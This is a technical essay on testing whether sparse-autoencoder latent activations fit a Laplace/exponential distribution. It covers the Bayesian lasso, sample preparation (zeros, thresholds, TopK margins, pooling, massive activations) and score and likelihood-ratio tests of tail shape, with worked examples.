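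The L1 method also does well when the coefficients have infinite variance. Gribonval and colleagues prove that its relative error then goes to zero as the vectors get longer, for any fixed ratio n/M. If the distribution has a finite fourth moment, as every member of the exponential power family does, least squares does better than L1 when n/M is below some threshold. Heavier tails lower that threshold, to about 0.04 at θ = 0.7.

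L1 also does well when most coefficients are exactly zero. With random Gaussian columns and no noise, it recovers k nonzero coefficients out of M perfectly from about 2ek·ln(M/k) measurements. For 60 active features out of 16,384, that is about 1,830 measurements, fewer than the 2,304 entries in a Gemma-2-2B vector. This result holds whether the nonzero coefficients are exponential, uniform, all equal or distributed in any other way.

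The incompressibility result concerns the case where all the latents have Laplace coefficients. It does not rule out a latent that is zero on 99.6% of tokens and exponential on the rest, because that distribution is very different from a Laplace.

### The Bayesian lasso

Another way to test the reverse reading is to assume the Laplace prior and compute the full posterior, not just its peak. Park and Casella (2008) did this for regression in *The Bayesian Lasso*, with a diabetes dataset of 442 observations and 10 predictors. They used Gibbs sampling, which draws from a posterior by updating one group of unknowns at a time.

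The full posterior agreed well with the ordinary lasso. The posterior medians were close to the lasso estimates, although no median was exactly zero, and every lasso estimate lay inside the corresponding 95% credible interval. For four of the predictors, the least-squares estimate fell outside the interval.

Park and Casella estimated λ by choosing the value that makes the observed responses most probable. They caution that this method is not meant for the ordinary lasso, where λ has a somewhat different role. In the Bayesian version, λ describes how large the coefficients tend to be, whereas in the ordinary lasso people tune it for good predictions, much as Anthropic tuned it for interpretable features.

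With 442 observations for 10 unknowns, the prior has little influence. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, proved that the agreement fails when there are many unknowns and most are zero. Their proof covers the simplest case, with one noisy reading per coefficient. With the usual λ, the lasso's squared error is close to the best that any method can guarantee for sparse vectors, but the posterior under the Laplace prior with the same λ stays much further from the true coefficients.

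The gap can be large. Suppose 10,000 coefficients are all zero, and we measure each one once with noise of variance 1. The usual tuning sets the soft threshold to √(2 ln 10,000) ≈ 4.3, which corresponds to a Laplace prior with b ≈ 0.23. About five times in six, no measurement exceeds the threshold and the lasso correctly returns all zeros. But a random draw from the posterior is typically off by about 0.3 in each coefficient, for a total squared error of about 1,000. The posterior mean has a total squared error of roughly 100, which is still much larger than that of the posterior mode, the lasso estimate.

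Castillo and colleagues explain this by arguing that no single value of b is both small enough to push thousands of coefficients to zero and large enough to make the real nonzero coefficients plausible. They conclude that the lasso works because of the geometry of the posterior mode, not because of its Bayesian interpretation, and they call the full posterior "a useless object". *Nearly optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression* (2017) adds that the posterior is inconsistent when one measures error by the sum of absolute differences, meaning that more data do not reliably bring it to the true coefficients.

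An SAE outputs only a point estimate, so a bad posterior doesn't harm its activations. It would matter if someone used the prior, for example, to put an error bar on an activation or to estimate how likely it is that an inactive latent's feature is present. Those numbers would come from the posterior, which is the part of the Laplace model that fails in sparse problems.

### What the Laplace interpretation is good for

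Burger and Lucka (2014) defend MAP estimation against the usual complaint that it is optimal only for the 0/1 loss, which makes sense for continuous quantities only as a limit. In *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems*, they construct an ordinary loss for which the MAP estimate is optimal. For one Laplace coefficient, this loss is the squared error, with 2λ|ẑ| added when the estimate ẑ has the wrong sign. Gribonval and Nikolova object that the goal of the estimate then depends on the assumed prior, when one would rather choose the goal first.

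The defence also doesn't apply to ReLU SAEs. Neither the coefficient nor the activation can be negative, so the sign is never wrong and the extra term disappears. This leaves only the squared error, which the posterior mean minimises.

Burger and Lucka also give a practical argument for the mode. They blurred an image of small bright spots, added noise and reconstructed it under an L1 prior. The MAP estimate came very close to the original, while the posterior mean was blurred and merged some of the spots. This result favours the L1 penalty but not the Laplace model, because the original image was mostly empty and the L1 prior would almost never produce such an image. When they drew random images from the prior, those were not sparse at all, and they suspected that MAP estimation would struggle to recover images like these.

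The Laplace interpretation is useful because it exposes assumptions that are hard to see in λ‖f‖₁, namely a single scale and the independence of latents and tokens. Researchers can then check these assumptions against data, as *Priors in Time* did for the independence of tokens.

Identifying what is wrong with a prior can also lead to a better one. In regression, Armagan, Dunson and Lee (2011) noted that the Bayesian lasso shrinks large coefficients too much and proposed a prior with heavier tails. *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020) reviews a prior with separate components for negligible and substantial coefficients. With this prior, both the posterior mode and the full posterior reach near-optimal rates in several settings. Mencattini and colleagues used similar reasoning to arrive at their spatial prior for SAEs.

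A prior can lead to a useful penalty even if it describes the data badly. These successes therefore don't show that the new priors are true, just as the success of L1 doesn't show that coefficients follow a Laplace distribution.

### What the penalty commits its user to

One can still derive the penalty from a Laplace prior, given Gaussian noise and MAP estimation. None of the results above contradicts this, and Gribonval calls it "one possible Bayesian interpretation" in the abstract.

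A researcher can use the L1 penalty without believing the Laplace prior. They can add λ‖f‖₁ to get zeros, judge the result by its reconstructions and labels, and have no view on how coefficients are distributed. Researchers commit themselves to the prior when they take a further step that only the prior can justify, such as reporting 2σ²/λ as the typical size of a feature or defending shrinkage as the right correction for noise.

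The weakest claim is that the penalty works best when the prior is true. A method can be the best one available for Laplace data and still do far better on other data. Even on Laplace data, the posterior mean has lower expected squared error than L1. In the compressed settings that resemble an SAE, L1 does best when the coefficients are mostly zero or have very heavy tails.

Showing that the prior is false is therefore not enough to show that the penalty does damage. To show damage, one has to compare trained SAEs, as Mencattini and colleagues do in their ablation. Similarly, if a latent's active magnitudes were exponential, that would be a fact about the feature or the encoder and would not make L1 better justified.

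## Choosing what to test and preparing the sample

Testing whether activations follow a Laplace distribution requires first choosing which latents to test, which tokens to run them on, whether to keep the zeros, and whether to pool the latents or test each one separately. These choices can matter more than the choice of test. Sample preparation alone can make a latent whose active magnitudes are exactly exponential appear to have much heavier tails than a Laplace, or lighter tails than a Gaussian.

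### Why the zeros must come out

*A comprehensive empirical power comparison of univariate goodness-of-fit tests* (Desgagné, Lafaye de Micheaux and Ouimet, 2020) compares 40 tests for the Laplace distribution. One of them uses a tail statistic, K, which is the average of |z|·log|z| over all values. Here z is a value minus the median, divided by the average distance from the median. The logarithm is natural, and the term counts as zero when z is zero. K is about 0.423 for a Laplace distribution and higher for distributions with heavier tails.

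Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens, and its active magnitudes are exactly exponential with mean 2. Since 99% of the values are zero, the median is 0 and the average distance from it is only 0.02. After dividing by that distance, the average active magnitude is 100 instead of 1, so K is 0.423 + log(100) ≈ 5.03. Desgagné and colleagues subtract a correction for skewness, which lowers this to 4.53. With 10,000 tokens, their test statistic would be about 254, where anything above 2 is significant at the 5% level.

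The zeros alone cause this result. An activation rate of p adds log(1/p) to K regardless of how the active magnitudes are distributed. K would still be 4.61 if every active magnitude were the same, with no tail. A latent with exponential magnitudes that is active on 0.1% of tokens would have a K of 7.33, so ranking latents by K on raw activations mostly ranks them by how rarely they activate.

It is better to examine how often a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. We can report the activation rate and test the latent's magnitudes when active against an exponential distribution.

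Researchers who build synthetic data for SAEs already make this split, but they use different distributions for the magnitudes. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) multiplies an on/off variable by an exponential magnitude plus a minimum value. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) draws the magnitudes from a Gaussian cut off at zero, with a mean and spread that can differ by feature. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution so narrow that 95% of the magnitudes lie between 0.61 and 1.63, which gives a K of only 0.03. Researchers chose these distributions rather than measuring them, so they aren't evidence about real latents.

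An off-the-shelf Laplace test is still the wrong test after dropping the zeros. It measures distances from the median, but an exponential distribution starts at zero and is lopsided around its median. For 1,000 exponential magnitudes, the skewness part of the test by Desgagné and colleagues would be about 14 standard errors from zero. The right test measures active magnitudes from zero and divides each by their mean to give z. K is then the average of z·log z, which is again 0.423 for an exponential.

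### Thresholds and memorylessness

Many SAEs set small values to zero even when they are positive, so the active magnitudes start at a threshold instead of at zero. The exponential distribution makes this easy to handle because it is memoryless. If X is exponential with mean m, the probability that it exceeds t + s, given that it already exceeds t, is

e^(−(t+s)/m) / e^(−t/m) = e^(−s/m)

The threshold t cancels, so the excess X − t is exponential with the same mean m whatever the threshold. With a mean of 2 and a threshold of 3, 22% of the values exceed the threshold, by an average of 2.

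No other continuous distribution has this property. The table gives the mean excess over three cut-offs, in units of each distribution's mean magnitude.

| Shape | Cut-off at zero | Cut-off at the mean | Cut-off at twice the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (θ = 2) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Laplace (θ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| θ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.90 |

Forgetting to subtract the threshold makes the tails look too light. If the magnitudes are exponential and the threshold equals their mean, the surviving values have a K of 0.105. That is well below the Gaussian's 0.284, and subtracting the threshold brings K back to 0.423.

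What to subtract depends on the SAE. A ReLU activation needs no correction because it is already a multiple of the distance above a threshold set by the encoder's offset, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in their work on gated SAEs. A JumpReLU activation still includes the threshold, so we have to subtract it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of JumpReLU for SAEs with a separate learned threshold for each latent. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (2024) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also have a learned threshold for each latent.

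During training, BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the cut-off changes from batch to batch. For use after training, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) replaces this cut-off with one fixed threshold for all latents, estimated by averaging the smallest positive activation over many batches. We can subtract this threshold from the activations, as long as we also used it to collect them.

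*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that BatchTopK thresholds were much higher than JumpReLU thresholds. As the number of active latents rose, the BatchTopK thresholds fell and the JumpReLU thresholds increased. Different SAEs may therefore expose different parts of the activation distribution.

A high threshold also makes an exponential result less informative. The test excludes activations below the threshold, so a latent that passes could still have a quite different distribution there. And as the threshold rises, the excesses over it become nearly exponential for every distribution in the exponential power family. For a Gaussian, the standard deviation of the magnitudes is 76% of their mean, but the standard deviation of the excesses over twice that mean is 89% of the mean excess, closer to the exponential's 100%.

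### TopK cut-offs

A TopK latent has no fixed threshold, because whether it is active on a token depends on how its score (the encoder's value before selection) compares with the other latents' scores. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) defines a latent's margin as how far its score would have to move to change the selection. For an active latent, this is its score minus the highest score that TopK rejected, or its score alone if that rejected score is negative.

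The margin is the right excess to test because it subtracts the rejected score, which belongs to another latent. Subtracting the lowest accepted score would give zero whenever the latent itself ranked kth. If a latent's scores are exponential with mean m and independent of the cut-off, each margin is also exponential with mean m, whatever the token's cut-off, so we can combine the margins from all tokens in one test.

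Some tokens may raise all the scores together, which would violate the independence assumption and make the latent's margins a mix of exponentials with different means. Grouping the tokens by cut-off and comparing the mean margins can check for this. A roughly constant mean supports the assumption, but a mean that rises with the cut-off is ambiguous because a heavy-tailed latent would also produce one, as the table above shows for θ = 0.5.

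Computing margins requires the rejected scores, which most people don't save. With only the activations, we can take the smallest positive activation on each token as its cut-off, and use the largest cut-off across all tokens as a fixed threshold. Any score above this threshold would have been kept on every token, so we can test the excesses over it. This discards a lot of data, and a few unusual tokens can push the threshold very high, so this method works best after removing outliers.

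### The pooling error

Pooling the active magnitudes of all latents into one histogram makes the tails look heavier, though it does help with the small samples from rare latents. Suppose two latents are both exactly exponential, with means 1 and 10, and each contributes half the sample. The overall mean is 5.5, and K is about 0.81. This is higher than even the 0.72 of the θ = 0.5 distribution, although neither latent has heavier tails than Laplace.

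The error has a simple formula. For a pool of exponential latents,

K = 0.423 + average of r·log r

where r is a latent's mean divided by the overall mean, and each latent counts in proportion to its number of active magnitudes. The second term is zero when all the means are equal and positive otherwise. If the means follow a log-normal distribution and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the term is 0.5, so K is 0.92.

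We can remove this term by dividing each latent's excesses by their own mean before pooling. This introduces a small bias in the other direction, because the mean is estimated from the same excesses it divides. With n magnitudes from an exponential latent, K averages about 1/(2n) too low. The bias is negligible for 1,000 magnitudes, but for 10 it lowers the average K from 0.42 to about 0.37.

Even a correctly scaled pool can look exponential when none of its latents are, because differences in their shapes can average out. An equal mix of Gaussian latents with a K of 0.28 and heavy-tailed latents with a K of 0.56 has an average K of 0.42, the same as a set of exponential latents. It is therefore better to compute K for each latent and look at how the values are distributed.

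A single latent's activations can also be a mixture, for example if it responds strongly to one word and weakly to several related ones. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of 205 hand-picked SAE features, deliberately includes five whose activations have two peaks. Rescaling does not remove this mixing, nor should it, because the mixture is the latent's real distribution. Heavy tails in one latent may therefore come from several lighter-tailed responses.

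### First tokens and massive activations

Some tokens have vectors so large that they distort everything computed from them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as extreme, nearly constant values in a few fixed entries of x, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. They can reach about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early layers. The residual stream carries them into later layers.

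Very few outliers are enough to change the result. Adding one magnitude of 100 to 999 exponential magnitudes with mean 1 raises K from 0.42 to about 0.71, almost the value for θ = 0.5. With ten such outliers among 1,000 magnitudes, K reaches 1.84.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much these tokens dominate a model's activity. They computed the share of the variance of x that lies along a single direction, the first principal component, which was up to 99.9%, and then recomputed it without certain tokens. The table gives their results for texts of up to 128 tokens.

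| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position is a common precaution against massive activations. It works for GPT-2, but for Llama only if the text begins with the special start token. It barely helps in Pythia and Qwen, because massive activations also occur later in the text.

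For these models, a limit on the length of x works better. Delisle and Tan removed every vector longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length in Qwen3-8B-Base. At the early and middle layers they tested, each limit removed about 0.8% of the tokens and lowered the dominant direction's share from over 99% to below 3%. All three limits gave the same result, so the outliers at those layers form a clearly separate group. At a later layer, the limit of 20 removed nothing, so the limit needs to be checked at each layer.

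The contamination affects a limited set of latents. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in a standard TopK SAE for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B had decoder columns pointing partly along the dominant direction. Across the models studied, such latents made up between 0.7% and 3.9% of those that were ever active. One can flag them before testing by checking whether their decoder columns have a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 with the dominant direction.

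The sample should also match the SAE's training data. Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, and Qwen Scope's training excluded extremely long vectors. An SAE's output on tokens excluded from its training may be meaningless. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without the longest vectors and evaluated it on all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance.

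Some SAEs rescale their inputs instead. Gao and colleagues rescale every vector to length one before encoding, which keeps a few very long vectors from dominating. A test on the resulting activations therefore concerns a feature's strength relative to the length of x.

Any rule for removing outliers should depend on the token's position or the length of x, never on the activation we are testing. Deleting the largest 1% of a latent's magnitudes because they look suspicious removes the tail we want to test. If the magnitudes are exponential, this lowers K from 0.42 to 0.39, so with 10,000 magnitudes the test would usually reject the exponential in favour of lighter tails.

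### Dead, rare and dense latents

A dead latent has no active magnitudes to test. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Their largest SAE had 7% dead latents, but without countermeasures the share reached 90%. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a protein structure model, with identical SAE settings. Any claim about "most latents" should therefore state whether it counts the dead ones.

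Testing rare latents requires a large sample. *Llama Scope* (2024) calls a latent inactive if it never fires in 100,000 tokens, but a latent with an activation rate of 0.001% would fire only once on average in a sample of that size. Collecting 1,000 active magnitudes from it would take about 100 million tokens. ContextBench excludes latents with activation rates below 0.001% or above 2%. A minimum count of active magnitudes is reasonable for a tail test too, but the results then apply only to the more frequent latents. Collections of a latent's top-activating examples cannot compensate for a small sample, because they contain only the upper tail.

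Dense latents, at the other extreme, are active on more than 10% of tokens. They are uncommon. Fewer than 0.06% of latents were this frequent in the 131,000-latent JumpReLU SAEs that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that dense latents tend to form pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Each pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the same arrangement for an SAE with one-dimensional input, where the best solution uses one latent for sparse input and two opposite latents for dense input.

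The two-sided Laplace distribution is relevant to these pairs after all. If the underlying quantity is Laplace, both latents should have exponential excesses with the same mean, as long as both encoders use the same scale. Testing each latent alone would not show whether the means match. Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents also track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context, so the magnitudes of these latents depend partly on how long the sampled texts are.

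### Rounding and ties

Language models often run in low-precision number formats, which can produce ties (exactly equal values). The bfloat16 format has only 128 distinct values between 1 and 2, so 1,000 activations in that range must include many ties. A sample from an exponential distribution should have none, because the distribution is continuous. Rounding hardly changes K, since it moves each value by at most 0.4%, but tests that take the logarithm of the gap between neighbouring values fail when the gap is zero.

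Subtracting a threshold makes rounding errors larger relative to the values that remain. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 values are 0.03 apart, so if a latent has a threshold of 4 and a mean excess of 0.3, its excesses can only change in steps of about a tenth of their mean. The simplest solution is to run the SAE in 32-bit precision even if the language model uses 16 bits, as Delisle and Tan did when training theirs. Each activation is then a sum of hundreds or thousands of rounded entries, so exact ties become rare.

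### A checklist

1. Set a minimum number of active magnitudes per latent, such as 1,000, and report how many latents are dead or fall short.
2. Put dense latents in a separate group and look for opposite pairs.
3. Sample tokens from the kind of text the SAE trained on, ideally one per document, since neighbouring tokens are not independent.
4. Remove start, end and padding tokens, then any token whose vector is more than 10 times the median length. Repeat the test with limits of 5 and 20.
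5. Record each latent's activation rate, then drop the zeros.
6. Subtract the cut-off. This is zero for ReLU, the latent's own threshold for JumpReLU, the shared threshold for BatchTopK, and the highest rejected score on the same token for TopK.
7. Run the encoder in 32-bit precision and count the remaining ties.
8. Divide each latent's excesses by their mean and test every latent separately, allowing for the number of tests. Pool only the rescaled values.

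## Measuring whether the tail is heavier or lighter than Laplace

After the preparation above, each latent has n positive magnitudes, measured from its cut-off. If they have the Laplace shape, they are exponentially distributed, which is the case θ = 1 in the exponential power family. Testing θ = 1 against other values of θ concentrates the test's power on detecting a heavier or lighter tail. The same calculation leads to an estimate of θ.

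For these magnitudes we need only the positive half of the family. Desgagné and Ouimet (2025), in *Omnibus goodness-of-fit tests for univariate continuous distributions based on trigonometric moments*, list it among 11 families for which they work out tests. They write λ for the shape. With θ for the shape and s for the scale, the density for x > 0 is

f(x) = θ / (s·Γ(1/θ)) · exp(−(x/s)^θ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. At θ = 1, s is the mean.

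### The slope of the likelihood at θ = 1

The log-likelihood of a sample is the sum of the log densities of its values. If the sample is exponential, the log-likelihood peaks near θ = 1, so its slope at θ = 1 is close to zero. If the true θ is 0.7, the log-likelihood keeps rising as θ falls below 1. A score test, which Rao introduced in 1948, uses the slope at the null value, θ = 1, as its statistic. It requires fitting only the null distribution, which for an exponential means computing the sample mean.

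For one magnitude x, the log density is

log θ − log s − log Γ(1/θ) − (x/s)^θ

At θ = 1, its slope in θ is

(1 − γ) − (x/s)·log(x/s)

The slope of log Γ contributes Euler's constant, γ ≈ 0.577. We don't know s, so we replace it with the sample's mean magnitude. The ratio x/s then becomes z, the magnitude divided by that mean, and the average slope over the sample is (1 − γ) − K ≈ 0.423 − K, where K is the tail statistic. If K is above 0.423, the slope is negative, so a smaller θ would fit better and the tail is heavier than Laplace. If K is below 0.423, a larger θ would fit better and the tail is lighter.

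The function z·log z is zero at z = 0 and z = 1 and negative in between, with a minimum of −0.37. Above 1 it rises faster than z, reaching 8.0 at z = 5 and 23 at z = 10. A sample therefore has a high K if it has a few very large values and many close to zero, which is also how the θ = 0.5 distribution differs from the Laplace.

### The variance of K

To turn K into a test, we need to know how much it varies between exponential samples. If we knew the scale, the variance of z·log z would be 2.31. Using the sample mean instead makes the variance much smaller, because z·log z and z have a correlation of 0.94. A sample with a high mean therefore tends to have a high average of z·log z, and dividing by the sample mean removes this shared variation.

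The general rule is to take the variance of the slope in θ and subtract its squared covariance with the slope in s, divided by the variance of the slope in s. For the exponential, the covariance has size 2 − γ ≈ 1.423 and the variance of the slope in s is 1, in units where s = 1. This leaves

2.314 − 1.423² = π²/3 − 3 ≈ 0.290

The standard deviation is 0.538, so the test statistic is

Z = √n·(K − 0.423)/0.538

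If the magnitudes are exponential, Z is approximately standard normal for large n, so we reject the exponential at the 5% level if |Z| exceeds 1.96. A positive Z indicates a heavier tail than the exponential, and a negative Z a lighter one. The general score statistic that Desgagné and Ouimet give is Z² here, which loses the sign. Using the known-scale variance by mistake would make Z almost three times too small, and the test would miss many real departures from the exponential.

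We can also calculate K for any shape in the family:

K = ψ(2/θ)/θ − log Γ(2/θ) + log Γ(1/θ)

where ψ is the slope of log Γ. The table shows the average Z that 1,000 magnitudes would give. The uniform distribution is the limit as θ grows.

| Shape | K | Average Z for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.193 | −13.5 |
| Gaussian (θ = 2) | 0.284 | −8.2 |
| θ = 1.5 | 0.328 | −5.5 |
| θ = 1.1 | 0.397 | −1.5 |
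| Laplace (θ = 1) | 0.423 | 0 |
| θ = 0.9 | 0.455 | 1.9 |
| θ = 0.7 | 0.549 | 7.4 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.720 | 17.5 |

With 1,000 magnitudes, the test would almost always detect a Gaussian or θ = 0.5, but it would detect θ = 0.9 only about half the time. Z also varies more between samples when the tail is heavier, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 for a Gaussian, 1 for an exponential, and about 2.2 for θ = 0.5.

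### Ten magnitudes by hand

Suppose a latent has ten active magnitudes, already measured from its cut-off. They add up to 20, so their mean is 2.

| Magnitude | z | z·log z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | −0.31 |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.28 |
| 4.4 | 2.20 | 1.73 |
| 8.0 | 4.00 | 5.55 |

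The last column adds up to 5.60, so K = 0.56. This value is about what θ = 0.7 would give, but Z = √10·(0.56 − 0.423)/0.538 = 0.80, which is well below 1.96.

The large-sample formula is rough for ten values. For n exponential magnitudes, the exact average of K is

1 + log n − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which is 0.374 for n = 10. The exact standard deviation is 0.149, compared with 0.170 from the formula. Using the exact values raises Z to 1.25, which is still not significant.

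The largest magnitude contributes 5.55 of the 5.60 total. If we drop it and divide the other nine by their own mean, K falls to 0.41, almost exactly the value for an exponential distribution. Whether this latent looks heavy-tailed therefore depends on a single token.

With a few dozen magnitudes, simulating the cut-offs for K is safer than relying on the normal approximation. Dividing by the mean removes the scale, so the distribution of K under the exponential depends only on n. We can draw 100,000 samples of n exponential values, compute K for each, and reject the exponential if the observed K falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the simulated values. One set of simulations works for every latent with the same n.

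### The two-sided tests

K comes from a test for the ordinary two-sided Laplace, where the centre is also unknown. Desgagné, Lafaye de Micheaux and Ouimet (2018), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for Laplace, Gaussian and exponential power distributions*, start from a family that allows asymmetry as well as different tails. They rescale the values as described earlier, using the median and the average distance d from it. Their score test then has two parts:

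- The first-power skewness is S = (mean − median)/d, which is positive if the values are skewed to the right.
- The first-power kurtosis is K.

For a large Laplace sample, the two parts are independent, and K has the same mean and variance as in the one-sided test. Estimating the median does not change this variance because, under a symmetric distribution, the slope in the centre is uncorrelated with the slope in θ.

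The proof is harder for the Laplace than for the other shapes they consider. Moving the centre changes |z|·log|z| at a rate that involves log|z|, which goes to minus infinity for values close to the median, so the standard theorems do not apply. Desgagné, Lafaye de Micheaux and Ouimet (2018) use a separate result to get around this problem in an early draft of the theory, *Asymptotic law of a modified score statistic for the asymmetric power distribution*. The draft defines the scale as half the average distance from the median, so its formulas don't match those in the later paper.

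In small samples, S and K are not independent. A sample that happens to be skewed also tends to have a high K. Desgagné and colleagues correct for this with the net kurtosis, K_net = K − S²/2, which they set to zero if it is negative. They then take its fourth root, which is closer to normally distributed. For an even number of values, the two statistics are

Z_S = √n·S / √(1 − 1.856/n^1.06)

Z_K = √n·(K_net^(1/4) − 0.806·(1 − 0.422/n^1.01)) / (0.257·√(1 − 1.950/n^0.92 + 39.349/n^2.3))

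The constant 0.806 is the fourth root of 0.423, and 0.257 is the matching standard deviation. For an odd number of values, the three corrections become, in the same order, 1 − 0.281/n^1.03, 1 − 0.198/n^0.86 and 1 − 3.827/n^1.04. Desgagné and colleagues obtained them by simulating a million Laplace samples of every size from 20 to 200 and fitting curves to the results.

At n = 20, the corrections lower the fourth root's expected value by 2% and its variance by 8%. At n = 1,000, they hardly matter. With the corrections, the false alarm rate stays within 0.1 percentage points of its nominal value at the sample sizes tested, from 20 to 200. To test for skewness and tail weight together, we add Z_S² and Z_K² and reject the Laplace at the 5% level if the sum is above 5.99. If we know that the distribution is symmetric, Z_K alone has more power.

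These tests suit signed data with an unknown centre, such as the projection of x onto a decoder column, rather than active magnitudes. If the data are signed but we know the centre is zero, as with SAEs whose latents can take either sign, we can take absolute values and use the one-sided test. Taking absolute values hides any difference between the two sides, so we should compute K for each side first.

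The fitted corrections are for the two-sided test, because they account for the median being estimated. A one-sided test on a small sample of magnitudes needs its own simulation, as described above. The R package *PoweR*, by Lafaye De Micheaux, Tran and colleagues, implements the two-sided test.

Desgagné and colleagues also extend the two-sided test to other null shapes, but only for θ of at least 1. Below 1, the equation for the centre can have several solutions, which makes the estimate unstable. The one-sided family has no centre to estimate, so we can fit and test shapes below 1 without this problem.

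### What K treats as a heavy tail

K summarises the whole distribution, so a distribution can have a lower K than the Laplace and still have a heavier tail. One example is Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Its tail falls as a power of the distance from the centre, which is eventually much slower than any exponential. Yet Desgagné and colleagues give its K as 0.386, below the Laplace value and about the same as for θ = 1.15.

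This distribution has a mean magnitude of 1. Of its magnitudes, 0.75% exceed five times the mean, compared with 0.67% for the Laplace, and 0.056% exceed ten times the mean, which is twelve times the Laplace's 0.0045%. But its peak is rounded like a Gaussian's, with fewer values near zero than the Laplace, and this lowers K by more than the rare extreme values raise it. Z would average −2.2 across samples of 1,000 magnitudes, so the test would usually classify the tail as significantly lighter than Laplace.

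K is 0.452 with 3 degrees of freedom and 0.693 with 2, so the sign of Z becomes positive as the power-law tail gets heavier. We can use this sign to tell which exponential power shape fits better. For a claim about a latent's most active tokens, we should also compare the observed shares beyond five and ten times the mean with those expected under an exponential.

### Estimating θ

Z depends on the sample size as well as the shape, so it is a poor measure of how far a latent is from exponential. With four times as many magnitudes, the same θ gives about twice the Z. An estimate of θ is a better measure because it does not scale with the sample size.

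The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the log-likelihood as large as possible. For any given θ, the best scale satisfies s^θ = θ·m, where m is the average of x^θ. Substituting this into the log density leaves a function of θ alone. Per magnitude, it is

ℓ(θ) = log θ − log Γ(1/θ) − (1 + log(θ·m))/θ

We can compute this over a grid of θ values, say from 0.2 to 5, and pick the θ that gives the highest value. At the peak, the average of y^θ·log y equals its expected value under that θ, where y is x divided by m^(1/θ). At θ = 1 this average is K, so the estimated θ is the shape against which the score test would give the least evidence.

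The likelihood-ratio test compares the peak with the value at θ = 1. Its statistic is

2n·(ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(1))

where θ̂ is the estimate. We reject θ = 1 at the 5% level if the statistic is above 3.84, which is 1.96². Desgagné and Ouimet show that this test and the score test have the same power against small departures in large samples. The score test is quicker because it does not need θ̂, but the likelihood ratio also gives a confidence interval. The 95% interval contains every θ whose ℓ(θ) is less than 3.84/(2n) below the peak.

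For the ten magnitudes above, measured in units of their mean, ℓ(1) is −1. ℓ peaks at θ̂ = 0.70, where it is −0.974, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 0.51. The interval runs from 0.23 to 2.06, so the ten values are compatible with a Gaussian, a Laplace and a tail much heavier than θ = 0.5. Reporting this interval is far more informative than saying the test did not reject.

For larger samples, a simpler interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is 1/√(nV), where

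V = ((1 + 1/θ)·ψ₁(1 + 1/θ) − 1)/θ³

and ψ₁ is the slope of ψ. At θ = 1, V is again 0.290, so the interval extends 3.64/√n on each side:

| Active magnitudes | 95% interval if θ̂ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.885 to 1.115 |
| 10,000 | 0.964 to 1.036 |
| 100,000 | 0.988 to 1.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.996 to 1.004 |

With 1,000 magnitudes, the interval widens from about ±0.05 at θ = 0.5 to about ±0.28 at θ = 2. For the ten magnitudes in the example, this method would give an interval that extends below zero, but θ cannot be negative, so the likelihood-ratio interval is better for small samples.

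Desgagné and colleagues ran the two-sided tail test on 96 errors from ocean temperature forecasts, using three null shapes. Z_K was −1.50 for the Laplace, 0.70 for θ = 1.5 and 2.15 for the Gaussian, so the test rejects only the Gaussian at the 5% level. Testing several shapes was useful because a test of the Laplace alone would have found no significant departure and would not have shown that θ = 1.5 fits better.

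### How many active tokens the test needs

To find the sample size, we need to know how quickly K changes as θ moves away from 1. The slope of K at θ = 1 is −(π²/3 − 3), or −0.290. Apart from the sign, this is n times the variance of K in large exponential samples. The average of Z is therefore about

−√n·(θ − 1)·√0.290

for θ close to 1. This agrees with the shift that Desgagné and colleagues derive for the two-sided test.

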